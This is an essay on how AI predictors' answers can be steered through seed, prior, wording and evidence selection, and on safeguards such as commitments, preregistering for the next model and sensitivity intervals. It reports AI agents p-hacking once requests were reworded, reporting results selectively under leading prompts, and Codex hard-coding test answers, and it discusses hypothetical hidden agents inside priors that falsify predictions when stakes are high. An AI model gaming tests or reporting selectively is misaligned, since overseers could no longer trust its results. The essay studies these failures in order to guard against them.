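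In NIST's method for generating elliptic curves, the designer publishes a seed and hashes it to get the curve. Anyone can check that the seed gives the curve, but the designer can try seeds until one gives a curve they like. Using a similar method and 41 graphics cards, researchers took seven hours to find a seed whose curve had a number beginning with BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in 4.3 billion tries. A builder who declares a predictor's training seed could likewise try many seeds first, although each try requires a training run.

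A German consortium called Brainpool tried to remove this freedom by deriving its seeds from the digits of the constant $e$. Bernstein and colleagues then counted how many other recipes would have looked just as natural:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which constant to use, such as π, $e$, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits, and whether to round | about 3 |
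| Which hash function to use | 10 |
| How to add a counter for trying the next candidate | 9 |
| How long the hash input is, and in which order to store its bytes | 12 |
| How to get the curve's two numbers from the seed | 8 |

These rounded figures multiply to about 880,000, and the team put the total number of recipes at about $2^{20}$, or a million. BADA55 appears in the relevant number for about one recipe in 130,000, so the team could expect around eight recipes to produce it. One of the recipes that produced it starts from cos(1) and has a plausible reason for every step. In the team's experience, people who see one such recipe find it inconceivable that there could be a million others.

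Stricter rules leave a designer fewer options. A designer who promises the "smallest" acceptable curve can still justify any of 294,912 combinations of criteria, while one who promises the fastest can justify fewer than 960. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that leaves only one option. They do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a real standard this way.

*Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) gives the general formula. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the options has the property a designer wants, and there are $N$ independent options, the designer finds at least one with probability

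$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which is close to $N\varepsilon$ when that product is small. If one training run in 20 produces the lean that a predictor's builder wants, 50 runs will produce it at least once with a probability of 92%.

Publishing a procedure is of little use unless someone runs it. Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's and found that it doesn't produce most of Brainpool's published curves. Of the sizes they checked, only the largest matched. A later document gave a procedure that does produce the published curves, but the team found no mention of the mismatch in Brainpool's documents.

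### Taking the choice away from the builder

This kind of selection is hard to detect afterwards. Chou and colleagues conclude that even an auditor with a model's code and data can miss it unless the builder registered its search in advance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the explanations companies give for automated decisions. Differences between random seeds were often larger than the effect of cherry-picking, so the paper recommends reducing hidden freedom of choice in advance. Theoretical work has also shown that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, no efficient test of a model's answers can find some kinds of planted behaviour.

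Taking the seed from a public source of randomness can reduce the builder's freedom. The builder commits to the whole training recipe except the seed, and names a future lottery draw or a future output of a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. (NIST launched one in 2013.) After the draw, the builder hashes the result to get the seed, trains once and commits to the weights.

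The builder might still claim that a run crashed and ask for another draw. If it could discard one run but had to accept the next, it would keep the first run when that run favored the answer it wanted, and otherwise draw again. If runs vary as much as the eight priors in the earlier illustration, this would shift the prior toward that answer by 0.20 in log-odds on average, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.55. The rules should therefore require a crashed run to restart with the same seed.

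A random seed also doesn't stop the builder from testing many recipes in private and registering one that has the bias they want whatever the seed. To prevent this, a standards body could set the recipe. Chou and colleagues similarly suggest that companies commit to public, general-purpose models, which have fewer settings to adjust. But the standards body could then choose a biased recipe itself. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator suspected of containing a backdoor, was a NIST standard. The body would have less reason to favour a particular drug if it set one recipe for many predictors, years before most of the queries.

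Several parties could also choose the seed together. The drug company, a patients' group and the regulator each pick a random number and post a salted hash of it. Once all three hashes are public, they reveal the numbers and hash them together to get the seed. If at least one party picked at random and kept its number secret, the others couldn't have aimed for a particular seed. The last party to reveal can work out the seed before the others, and might withhold its number if it dislikes the result. But it would have to train the predictor to know which way it will lean, so a one-hour deadline for revealing the numbers prevents this if training takes weeks, though not if the predictor is a small network that trains in minutes.

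A log of all training runs would let readers correct for a builder's search over priors, though it wouldn't prevent the search. For example, readers could make allowances if they knew that the builder had picked the best of eight priors. The builder would have to register each run before starting it, and even then the log couldn't prove that there were no other runs. A company would struggle to hide the training of a leading language model, but fine-tuning is far cheaper and so easier to hide, and the Llama example suggests that the fine-tuning seed can matter too.

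Outsiders can also train their own predictors and compare predictions. They may not need many models, since in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied set closely reproduced the amount of disagreement among roughly two million. A regulator could use such a set to estimate how much freedom the builder had on a given query, and treat the answer with more caution where the models disagree.

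Showing that the builder used that freedom is harder. Suppose outsiders rerun the committed recipe with 20 random seeds and object if the builder's predictor is more lenient about drugs than all 20. An honest builder would fail this test by bad luck one time in 21. But a builder who had secretly kept the most lenient of eight runs would fail only 8 times in 28 (29%), because at least one of the 20 reruns would usually be even more lenient.

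Another option is to correct the predictors where they disagree. Chou and colleagues tested an algorithm called Reconcile, which finds groups of cases where two models disagree, uses known outcomes to correct the model that is further off, and repeats. It settled most disagreements, usually in favour of the reference model. In the rearrest data, though, the decision stayed reversed after Reconcile ran for 31% of defendants when the second model was chosen to reverse it, compared with 7.5% when the second model was chosen at random. This is partly because a random model often already agrees with the reference model. Reconcile also needs outcomes, so it can't settle queries that never resolve.

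Singh and Castillo avoid choosing among their models by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score any model produces. Compared with models trained without their fairness step, this cut false alarms from 43% to 28% but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. A drug regulator would presumably want the highest risk score instead. Under either rule, somebody has to decide which models belong in the set before the query arrives.

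### A lean that nobody chose

A prior can also be biased unintentionally. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how this could happen to a prior that favours short programs. In its purest form, such a prior gives some weight to every program that reproduces the data. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of those. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using such a prior to make important decisions, they could try to influence those decisions. They would make an easily located part of their universe reproduce that person's data accurately, then switch to false data when a prediction mattered.

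A program like this could be short, because it only has to specify simple physical laws and a place to read the output, which the beings produce. A direct explanation of the predictor's data has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from, which might take more bits. Christiano therefore worried that hypotheses containing agents could get much of the weight.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead expect the prior to favour honest theories without hidden agendas. Their design rewards theories that are compact and that predict the data well with little computation. A hidden agent would count against a theory in both respects. If describing the agent takes ten extra bits, the theory's prior weight falls by a factor of 1,024. The agent's planning also uses computation that the theory needs for its predictions,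 so the theory fits the data less well. If it loses a tenth of a bit per observation, its weight falls by another factor of 1,024 after 100 observations, for a total of about a million.

The first objection, that adding an agent makes a theory longer, doesn't fully answer Christiano, because it assumes the theory was already complete without the agent. In Christiano's scenario the agents evolve inside a simulated universe, so the program doesn't have to describe them and may be shorter than one without them. The second objection, about computation, is more convincing. Simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would take far more computation than any real predictor has, and Christiano's argument concerns an idealised prior that ignores running time. A real predictor seems more likely to pick up agents from its training process or from text written by people, and neither objection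 establishes how likely that is.

A commitment can't prevent a bias, whether deliberate or unintended, but it gives researchers a fixed object to examine. Without one, a builder could respond to a worrying result by saying that the model has since changed. If the builder has committed to the weights and eventually opens them, researchers can study the same file for years, including with methods that didn't exist when the builder posted the hash. They can also run an important query thousands of times with small variations, to look for a hypothesis that predicts well until the stakes are high. If they find in five years that the liver predictor underestimates immune reactions, they can use the old receipts to work out which drugs it wrongly cleared.

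## How can answers still be steered after the commitment?

A commitment fixes the predictor, but whoever asks the question still chooses the evidence and wording, and can decide which answers to show others. The builder may also have left some settings open, such as how many hypotheses the system samples. Any of these choices can steer an answer without changing the prior.

### Same prior, different evidence

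Suppose the liver predictor has a committed prior of 0.5 for damage, and ten patients have taken the blood test, four with high readings and six with low ones. A harmful drug gives 60% of patients a high reading and a harmless one gives 20%, so each high reading triples the odds of damage. Each low reading halves them, because 40% of patients on a harmful drug get one, compared with 80% on a harmless drug.

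| Readings in the context | Posterior odds | Posterior for damage |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 81 to 64 | 0.56 |
| Only the six low ones | 1 to 64 | 0.02 |
| Only the four high ones | 81 to 1 | 0.99 |

Every reading is genuine, and every answer follows from the committed prior by Bayes' rule, so a rerun would confirm all three answers. The drug company lowers the log-odds by 4.39 when it leaves out four readings, about six times as much as the late chooser gained by picking among eight priors.

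A predictor can resist this if it has an accurate model of how the company selected the readings. If the context includes the fact that ten patients took the test, and the predictor expects the company to hide bad results, it should infer that the four missing readings were high and go back to 0.56. Kasy and Spiess's regulator gets the same protection by having the company list its data beforehand and assuming the worst about anything missing. If the context omits the total, the predictor has to estimate how many results are missing.

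Adding material to the context can also mislead a predictor. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) tested two coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, on the data and code from 54 papers. When the agents also received the original papers, they did modestly better overall, but these papers biased their answers on tasks where reproduction was impossible. A company that attaches its own summary to its trial data might bias a predictor in a similar way.

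### Wording, sampling and silence

As described earlier, a small change to a prompt can move a language model's stated probability by about 0.12, roughly one standard deviation in the eight-prior illustration. A user who can't change the prior can search over wordings of the question instead. If eight equally reasonable wordings have independent effects of that size, keeping the most favourable answer again gains the user 0.71 in log-odds.

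The question's wording also determines what the answer is about. A company could ask about "liver damage that needs hospital treatment within 12 weeks", get a low probability, and advertise it as evidence that the drug is safe for the liver.

A leading prompt can change an AI agent's verdict by changing which results it reports. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a companion study to Alizadeh and colleagues' paper, in which a prompt favouring confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistical analysis but chose different results to report. In the main study, such a prompt improved the performance of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 62% to 74% on reproducible results, but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%, a loss that testing only on reproducible results would have missed.

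If the system samples only a few hypotheses per query, a user can also steer the answer by rewording the question until the sample omits an important one. Suppose the hypothesis generator proposes contamination in 30% of its draws, and the system makes three draws per query. The system then misses contamination 34% of the time, and when it does, its answer is about 0.75 instead of 0.43. A critic of the drug who tries five trivially different wordings has an 88% chance of getting the higher answer at least once. With ten draws per query, that chance falls to 13%. The manifest should therefore fix the number of draws, and a larger number makes this kind of steering less likely to work.

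A manifest can also fix the guardrail's threshold for withholding answers, but the guardrail's estimate of harm still depends on the context. A company that expects a bad answer could add a report to the context claiming that bad publicity would make patients abandon a life-saving medicine. If the estimated harm from releasing the answer then crosses the threshold, the regulator gets "noprediction". Somebody also has to decide what a missing answer means. If the regulator treats it as an absence of bad news, the company benefits from having provoked it.

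A builder who has committed to a predictor's weights can also change its answers by replacing the software around it, such as the search tool or the code that turns text into a number. In *Read Paper Write Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers. GPT-5.4 did better inside an agent program called OpenCode than inside two others, one of them OpenAI's own.

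### Rehearsing in private

Pre-registration in science relies on the data not existing yet, but anyone with access to a released predictor can run it at any time. A company can try a hundred combinations of wording and evidence in private, find one that gives 0.10, register it as the plan, and then run it in public. The registration's date is real and the company follows the plan exactly, but it already knew the result when it registered.

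Freezing the predictor makes it easier to steer answers. Because the builder can't change the system after the commitment, the company can be sure that a question it tests in private will get the same answer in public, to within rounding. The builder can run these tests even before release, since it already has the weights.

Rehearsal takes little time when software does the searching. *p-hacking-skills*, a package for research and teaching on p-hacking, includes an artificial dataset in which the true effect is zero and 25,920 analyses are defensible. Its search tried at most 60 of them per trial and found a significant result in 48% of trials, taking a median of about one second for each false result.

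### Binding an analysis to the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make rehearsal much less useful. Their concern is with researchers who use language models to label data, and who can adjust the prompt until the labels support a hypothesis. The researcher does the following:

1. Settle the whole procedure using existing models.
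2. Register it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The researcher can't test prompts on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a prompt that manipulates one model often fails on the next. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could reject new models until a convenient one appeared. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families, setting limits on price, test scores and unusable outputs, and saying in advance what happens if a new family appears. Their template also has researchers specify the full prompt, the randomness settings, the exact items and how they will treat invalid answers.

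Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models saw 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. Nobody had changed these people's diets between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, randomness and batching, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of pairs.

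| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Hacks as a share of all usable combinations | 12% | 24% |

The last row is calculated from their published results. In the diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all combinations, so searching on old models gave almost no advantage. In the review task the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the manipulation did carry over.

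Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. One of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model worked on Grok.

These results are encouraging, but many of the diary hacks were probably luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. A lucky result tends to disappear on any new model, so the diary task is weak evidence of how well a strong, deliberate manipulation would carry over.

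Thomas and colleagues checked several ways to get around the protocol. A researcher could register the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed. When the eligible models were restricted to one company, at least 50% failed, though the samples were small. Real effects could still be detected after the change of model. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected this about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

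Waiting for a new model without registering wouldn't be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be fooled by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who was still free to search the configurations would have found one that worked. The protocol's drawback is the wait, which would have had a median of 10 days and a mean of 14.5.

A builder could also commit to eight priors and reveal only one, just as a researcher could register many configurations and report only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another eventually makes every plan public.

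The protocol has a larger gap for AI predictors because it binds the person asking but not the predictor's builder. If the plan is public, a builder with an interest in the drug could read it and choose the next model's prior to get a favorable answer to the registered query.

### What a plan should fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) covers studies that use AI systems in place of human subjects. Researchers using its template specify the exact model version, the complete prompts and the randomness settings. For online models they also give the date of access, since companies can change a model without renaming it. Researchers who let the model look things up must describe the document collection and how they filter it, which would prevent some of the selective evidence in the liver example. They also specify how they will treat refusals and failed responses,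 the limits on computation and the main statistical test.

Vaccaro shows how much these choices matter in a study of *anchoring*, people's tendency to let an arbitrary number pull their estimates towards it. She tested every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the arbitrary number and the true answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. On an index where human results usually fall between 0.3 and 0.6, the 2,430 combinations gave results from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

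Vaccaro addresses rehearsal by having researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. If a company admitted to trying 15 wordings with effects like those in the eight-prior illustration, a reader could subtract 0.87 from the log-odds, but a dishonest company would say it had tried only one. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. Thomas and colleagues' protocol depends less on honesty, because researchers register the plan before the model exists.

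Some economists have doubted that such plans are worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the plans are needed because expense no longer discourages people from searching. She adds that researchers can register a set of prompts and models with a rule for combining the results. For the liver predictor, a regulator could register eight wordings and use the average log-odds. If the wordings' effects are independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation due to wording from 0.5 to 0.18.

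### Do AI analysts exploit their freedom?

A company might leave the search to an AI agent, and a regulator might use one to gather evidence. Several experiments have tested what such agents do when they can choose how to do an analysis.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents on four published papers that had found no effect. (Andrew Hall, who proposed the AI judges for prediction markets, is a coauthor.) They used eight prompts and ran 640 sessions, an average of ten for each combination of agent, paper and prompt. According to *p-hacking-skills*, both agents refused an outright request for significant results and called it misconduct. When the researchers reworded the request as a legitimate technical task, both agents complied and searched many analyses for the most significant result. The wording of the request seems to have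 influenced the agents more than its substance.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, studied a larger set of 4,946 runs, using four models and three datasets. All analysts given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity. In the prompts, the researchers told some analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and told others to look for support for it. The most confirmation-seeking analysts supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset.

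An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs that were most strongly instructed to seek confirmation, compared with 23% of those given a neutral prompt. The rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not eliminate it.

Two results from Bertran and colleagues suggest limits on steering. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. When they gave the analysts one human team's documented method and allowed justified departures from it, the estimates clustered around that team's result, so the detailed plan left little room for steering in that case.

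Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents a belief can steer their results, even when no prompt asks for a particular result. They told agents to analyse data rigorously and assigned them opposing views on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The gap between the agents shrank but didn't disappear when they shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

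The two studies' results may differ because Miao and colleagues required agents to search through many models, while Bertran and colleagues did not. In the Miao study, each agent had to fit ten models in each of ten rounds, look at the results after every round, and finally report one of the 100. Agents prompted with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they explored different kinds of analysis, and again when they chose what to report. In one example, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate. The agent prompted to oppose immigration treated it as evidence, while the agent prompted to favour immigration attributed it to differences between countries and looked for another model. If this explanation is right, limiting how often an agent can look at results before reporting may matter more than removing opinions from its prompt.

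Reviewers can't easily spot such steering in a finished report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of Miao and colleagues' 160 reports. Human experts examined 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of those. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost \$1.68.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have run. If $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from an agreed collection, and $t_0$ is the reported result, the *m-value* is

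$$m = 2 \min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

A regulator could adapt this to a predictor by running the committed system on 1,000 reasonable combinations of wording and evidence. If only 12 gave a probability of liver damage as low as the one the company reported, the m-value would be 0.024. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been selected at random from the collection.

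Jessica Hullman (2026) warns in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* against treating alternative analyses as random draws, because only one process produced the data. The m-value depends on which alternatives someone includes, and a company could make its answer look typical by adding similar ones. The regulator would therefore have to fix the set of alternatives before seeing the company's answer.

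For this kind of check, the log should include an agent's code as well as its written account of what it did. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, describe "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the written account. They also report that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs didn't fit the categories drawn up to classify them.

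### Sealing both sides

The builder's commitment prevents it from fitting the prior to the query, and the next-model protocol makes it hard for users to fit the query to the predictor. Combining them would restrain both. Nobody appears to have worked this out for AI predictors, but the exchange could go like this:

1. An independent party, such as a public health agency, writes the queries and fixes the evidence for each. It posts a salted hash of these before anyone outside the builder can use the predictor.
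2. The builder posts its commitment to the full manifest, still without having seen the queries.
3. The independent party opens the queries, and an auditor runs the committed predictor once on each.
4. The auditor logs every answer, including each "noprediction".

Suppose a company could choose among eight priors and eight wordings, with independent, additive effects. If it chose both after seeing the answers, it would gain 1.42 in log-odds on average, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.81. If it had to fix the prior beforehand but could still choose the wording, it would gain 0.71 in log-odds. Under the exchange, it gains nothing from choosing late, because neither side sees the other's choice in time.

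The queries must be secret as well as fixed. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the experimenters published a hash of a dataset on Quran recitation before any run, but the agents could see the data. Codex scored far better than Claude Code, partly by writing answers for particular items into its programs. Its three programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded identifiers, while Claude Code's contained none. A builder who can see the queries could likewise fit the predictor to them.

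*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) withheld the final test data until the agents had finished searching. Three agent searches, with 661 experiments in all, looked for better ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A separate program scored each attempt, and a log recorded all of them. On the data available during the search, the three resulting methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then scored the methods once on the withheld data, which covered 2017 to 2025. Two still beat the average, by 5% and 19%, but the third was 9% worse.

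Shin warns that the agent's language model might have learned about those later years in training, so hiding a file doesn't guarantee that its contents are new to the model. The agents also drifted from a written instruction not to combine the method with others. Shin notes that such instructions don't bind an agent the way executable code does, so the auditor's software should enforce the limit of one run per query.

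The exchange would be impractical for many uses, because evidence fixed in January can't include a blood test taken in June. The independent party could instead commit to a rule, such as "every reading from every registered trial", but someone would still have to write the unexpected questions. Those questions could wait for the next version of the predictor. With one version per quarter, the average wait would be about 45 days, which is too long for a disease outbreak. Thomas and colleagues' wait was much shorter, but it depended on four companies releasing models.

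Secrecy also achieves little when the query is easy to guess, as when one drug is up for approval. And the independent party now chooses the evidence, so it could steer the answers itself. Letting the company and its critics each add evidence before the seal would make omissions less likely, but it would also let both sides add misleading material.

Logging can't capture every query once a builder releases the weights, because anyone can try queries on their own machine before asking them on the record. A builder that keeps the weights private can route every query through a logged service, but users can open several accounts and the builder can run an unlogged copy. A public log of full answers would also expose patients' records and dangerous information. Publishing only salted hashes of the queries and answers would avoid that while still showing how many times people asked. Readers need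 that number to correct for people trying many queries until they get the answer they want.

The exchange works best for expensive, scheduled and infrequent decisions, such as drug approvals. A doctor who needs an answer about one patient this afternoon can't wait for the exchange, but can still supply all the evidence, ask once and keep the receipt.

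## Should the prior be published, kept secret under commitment, or varied?

A builder can publish its prior in full, or post only a hash and release the files later. It can also report how the answer changes across an agreed set of priors. The US central bank has argued for years over how much to publish about one of its predictive models, and its experience is the best guide to the first two policies.

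### A model that the banks can read

Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps set the bank's capital requirement, the cushion it must hold against losses. Under the Fed's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019), no bank gets information about the test that the public lacks, but the Fed kept many details of its models from both the banks and the public.

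In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) put its stress test models out for public comment and proposed to do the same with later changes. One supporter of the plan cited the staff's view that openness would give people confidence in the test's fairness and that outsiders' comments would help improve the models (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

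Michael Barr cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to buy more of the assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They could also make their balance sheets look better for the test, or take out hedges they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. Barr also worries about a "model monoculture", in which banks stop developing their own view of risk and crowd into the same favoured assets. An accidental blind spot in the model would then do much more damage than it did when nobody knew where it was.

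Nobody has yet measured how much banks will adapt. Barr notes that the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. The trade groups that welcomed the reform represent the banks being tested, and industry groups had sued the Fed in December 2024 to get more openness.

### How people adapt to a known rule

Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. A decision-maker announces a rule, and the people it will judge can change their features before they apply. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a version in which people can make only limited changes, and do so only to turn a rejection into an approval. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) adds the condition that the benefit of approval outweighs the burden of changing. A loan applicant might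 open or close a credit card to raise a credit score, without becoming any more likely to repay.

Suppose a predictor gives each drug a safety score. A hundred drugs await a decision, one at each score from 0 to 99, and those at 60 or above are actually safe. A company can raise its drug's score by up to 10 points by recruiting healthier patients for its trial, without changing the drug.

| Pass mark | What companies do | Unsafe drugs approved | Safe drugs blocked |
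|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Aim for 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | Aim for 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Aim for 60, because the mark is secret and they guess wrong | 0 | 10 |

If the regulator publishes a mark of 60, companies raise the scores of the ten drugs at 50 to 59 enough to pass. A published mark of 70 prevents this, because only the safe drugs can reach it. Keeping the mark of 70 secret makes the results worse, because companies with drugs at 60 to 69 think they have already passed and don't raise their scores, so their drugs fail. The extra error from hiding a rule is called the *price of opacity*, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) proves that it is positive in cases much like this one.

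The result for a published 70 depends on every company being equally able to adapt. If half of them can't afford to, the regulator makes about five mistakes per hundred drugs at any published mark from 60 to 70, either approving unsafe drugs from companies that can adapt or blocking safe ones from the rest. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) shows how to set an upper limit on the mistakes added by publishing. It compares the best secret rule, on the generous assumption that nobody adapts to it, with the best published rule once everyone has adapted. Here the secret rule makes no mistakes and the published rule makes five per hundred drugs, so publishing adds at most five. The comparison requires an estimate of how hard it is for people to change their features, but it doesn't require releasing the rule. A builder could therefore estimate the damage before publishing, which matters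 because, as Barr points out, there is no way to "un-disclose" a model.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would be partly protected. Given the information that companies had read the rule, it would treat a score just above the mark as weak evidence of safety. But a predictor with fixed training data is trained mostly on trials that companies ran before they could read the rule. In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design, observations made after deployment enter the dataset only for a later training run, so each version is likely to lag behind the people who adapt to it.

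### Publishing some parts and sealing others

Publishing everything has drawbacks besides adaptation. A competitor could copy the predictor, and anyone could rehearse queries on it in private. A worse problem for the Scientist AI is that someone with the weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail that withheld the answer about the toxin, because that guardrail is a check that surrounding code makes before releasing a prediction. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of deliberate misuse from their safety argument.

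Most of these drawbacks come from publishing the weights, but critics would learn more from the written prior, the rules for choosing data and the list of sources. Companies often release the weights and disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Training data and computing power were among the areas where companies disclosed the least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential companies that release their weights, averaged only 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls a model open if anyone can download its weights, and a company transparent if it discloses a lot about what it does. Open weights let outsiders test a prior but don't show them where it came from.

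The average fell partly because of new questions and newly included companies, but some firms did withdraw information. AI21 Labs reported its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. But IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. California's training-data transparency act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, may also lead other companies to disclose more.

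A sealed commitment avoids copying and makes rehearsal and adaptation harder, but it also delays criticism. If a predictor answers 1,000 queries a month and the builder unseals the files after a year, a flaw that a reader would have spotted in the first month affects about 11,000 more answers. An inspector who sees the files in confidence can shorten the delay, but one inspector will miss things that a hundred hostile readers would find.

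Some parties can also work out a secret prior more easily than others. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) observes that people keep trying to game a rule they can't see. A large drug company with 500 past answers can train an imitation of the predictor, while a small one with a single drug has to guess. Full publication removes this advantage, whereas the Fed's rule of equal information only stops officials from favouring one bank.

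A builder can also publish only part of the information. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a decision-maker that reveals true but incomplete facts about its rule, which can raise accuracy by helping qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to pass too. The builder of a predictor could sensibly publish the written prior and the data rules immediately, show the weights to an inspector, and publish the weights when it retires that version, unless they would still be dangerous. Nobody appears to have proposed this exact arrangement, and it would need testing. If the builder is unsure about some part, it has reason to seal that part first, because publication can't be undone.

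### Reporting a range instead of a number

All of this assumes that the builder has to back one prior. With *sensitivity analysis*, the builder can instead repeat a calculation with different inputs and report how much the result changes. For example, the builder could update the three priors for liver damage from the first example on evidence that is three times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it isn't, and compare the results with those from evidence that is 300 times as likely.

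| Prior | Posterior, evidence ratio 3 | Posterior, evidence ratio 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

With the weaker evidence, a regulator who blocks drugs above 50% learns that the decision depends on the prior. Every prior in the set leads to the same decision when the evidence is stronger, so it no longer matters who chose the prior.

Even after strong evidence, the highest odds are still 16 times the lowest in both columns, as they were before it. The evidence only moves the range relative to the decision threshold. At a threshold of 50%, any evidence ratio above 4 or below 1/4 puts all three posteriors on the same side, so a second high blood test, which makes the ratio 9, would be enough. At a threshold of 99%, even a ratio of 300 leaves them on different sides.

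Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, turn this idea into a general method. Their *hacking interval* runs from the smallest to the largest result that an analyst could get by making different reasonable choices. (They use "hacking" only for the choices of honest researchers, not for cheating.) In the simpler form, someone lists the permitted choices, and a computer finds the extremes. For a set of priors $\Pi$ this gives

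$$\Big[\ \min_{p \in \Pi} P_p(H \mid E),\ \ \max_{p \in \Pi} P_p(H \mid E)\ \Big]$$

which is 0.43 to 0.92 for the single blood test. One of their own examples predicts an outcome by averaging the nearest $k$ cases in the data. The best-fitting choice, $k = 5$, predicts 0.6, but letting $k$ vary by two in either direction gives anything from 0.57 to 0.70.

A narrow interval can strengthen a result. Coker and colleagues cite a study of smoking and broken bones that compared matched pairs of women, who could be paired in many defensible ways. Among the pairings with at least 30 pairs in which only one woman had a fracture, the least favourable still gave a p-value of 0.003.

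Nobody can list the reasonable priors inside a neural network, so the second form of the method is more useful there. A *tethered* interval admits every model $f$ that fits the data nearly as well as the best one:

$$\min_f\, t(f) \ \text{ and } \ \max_f\, t(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f) \le \theta$$

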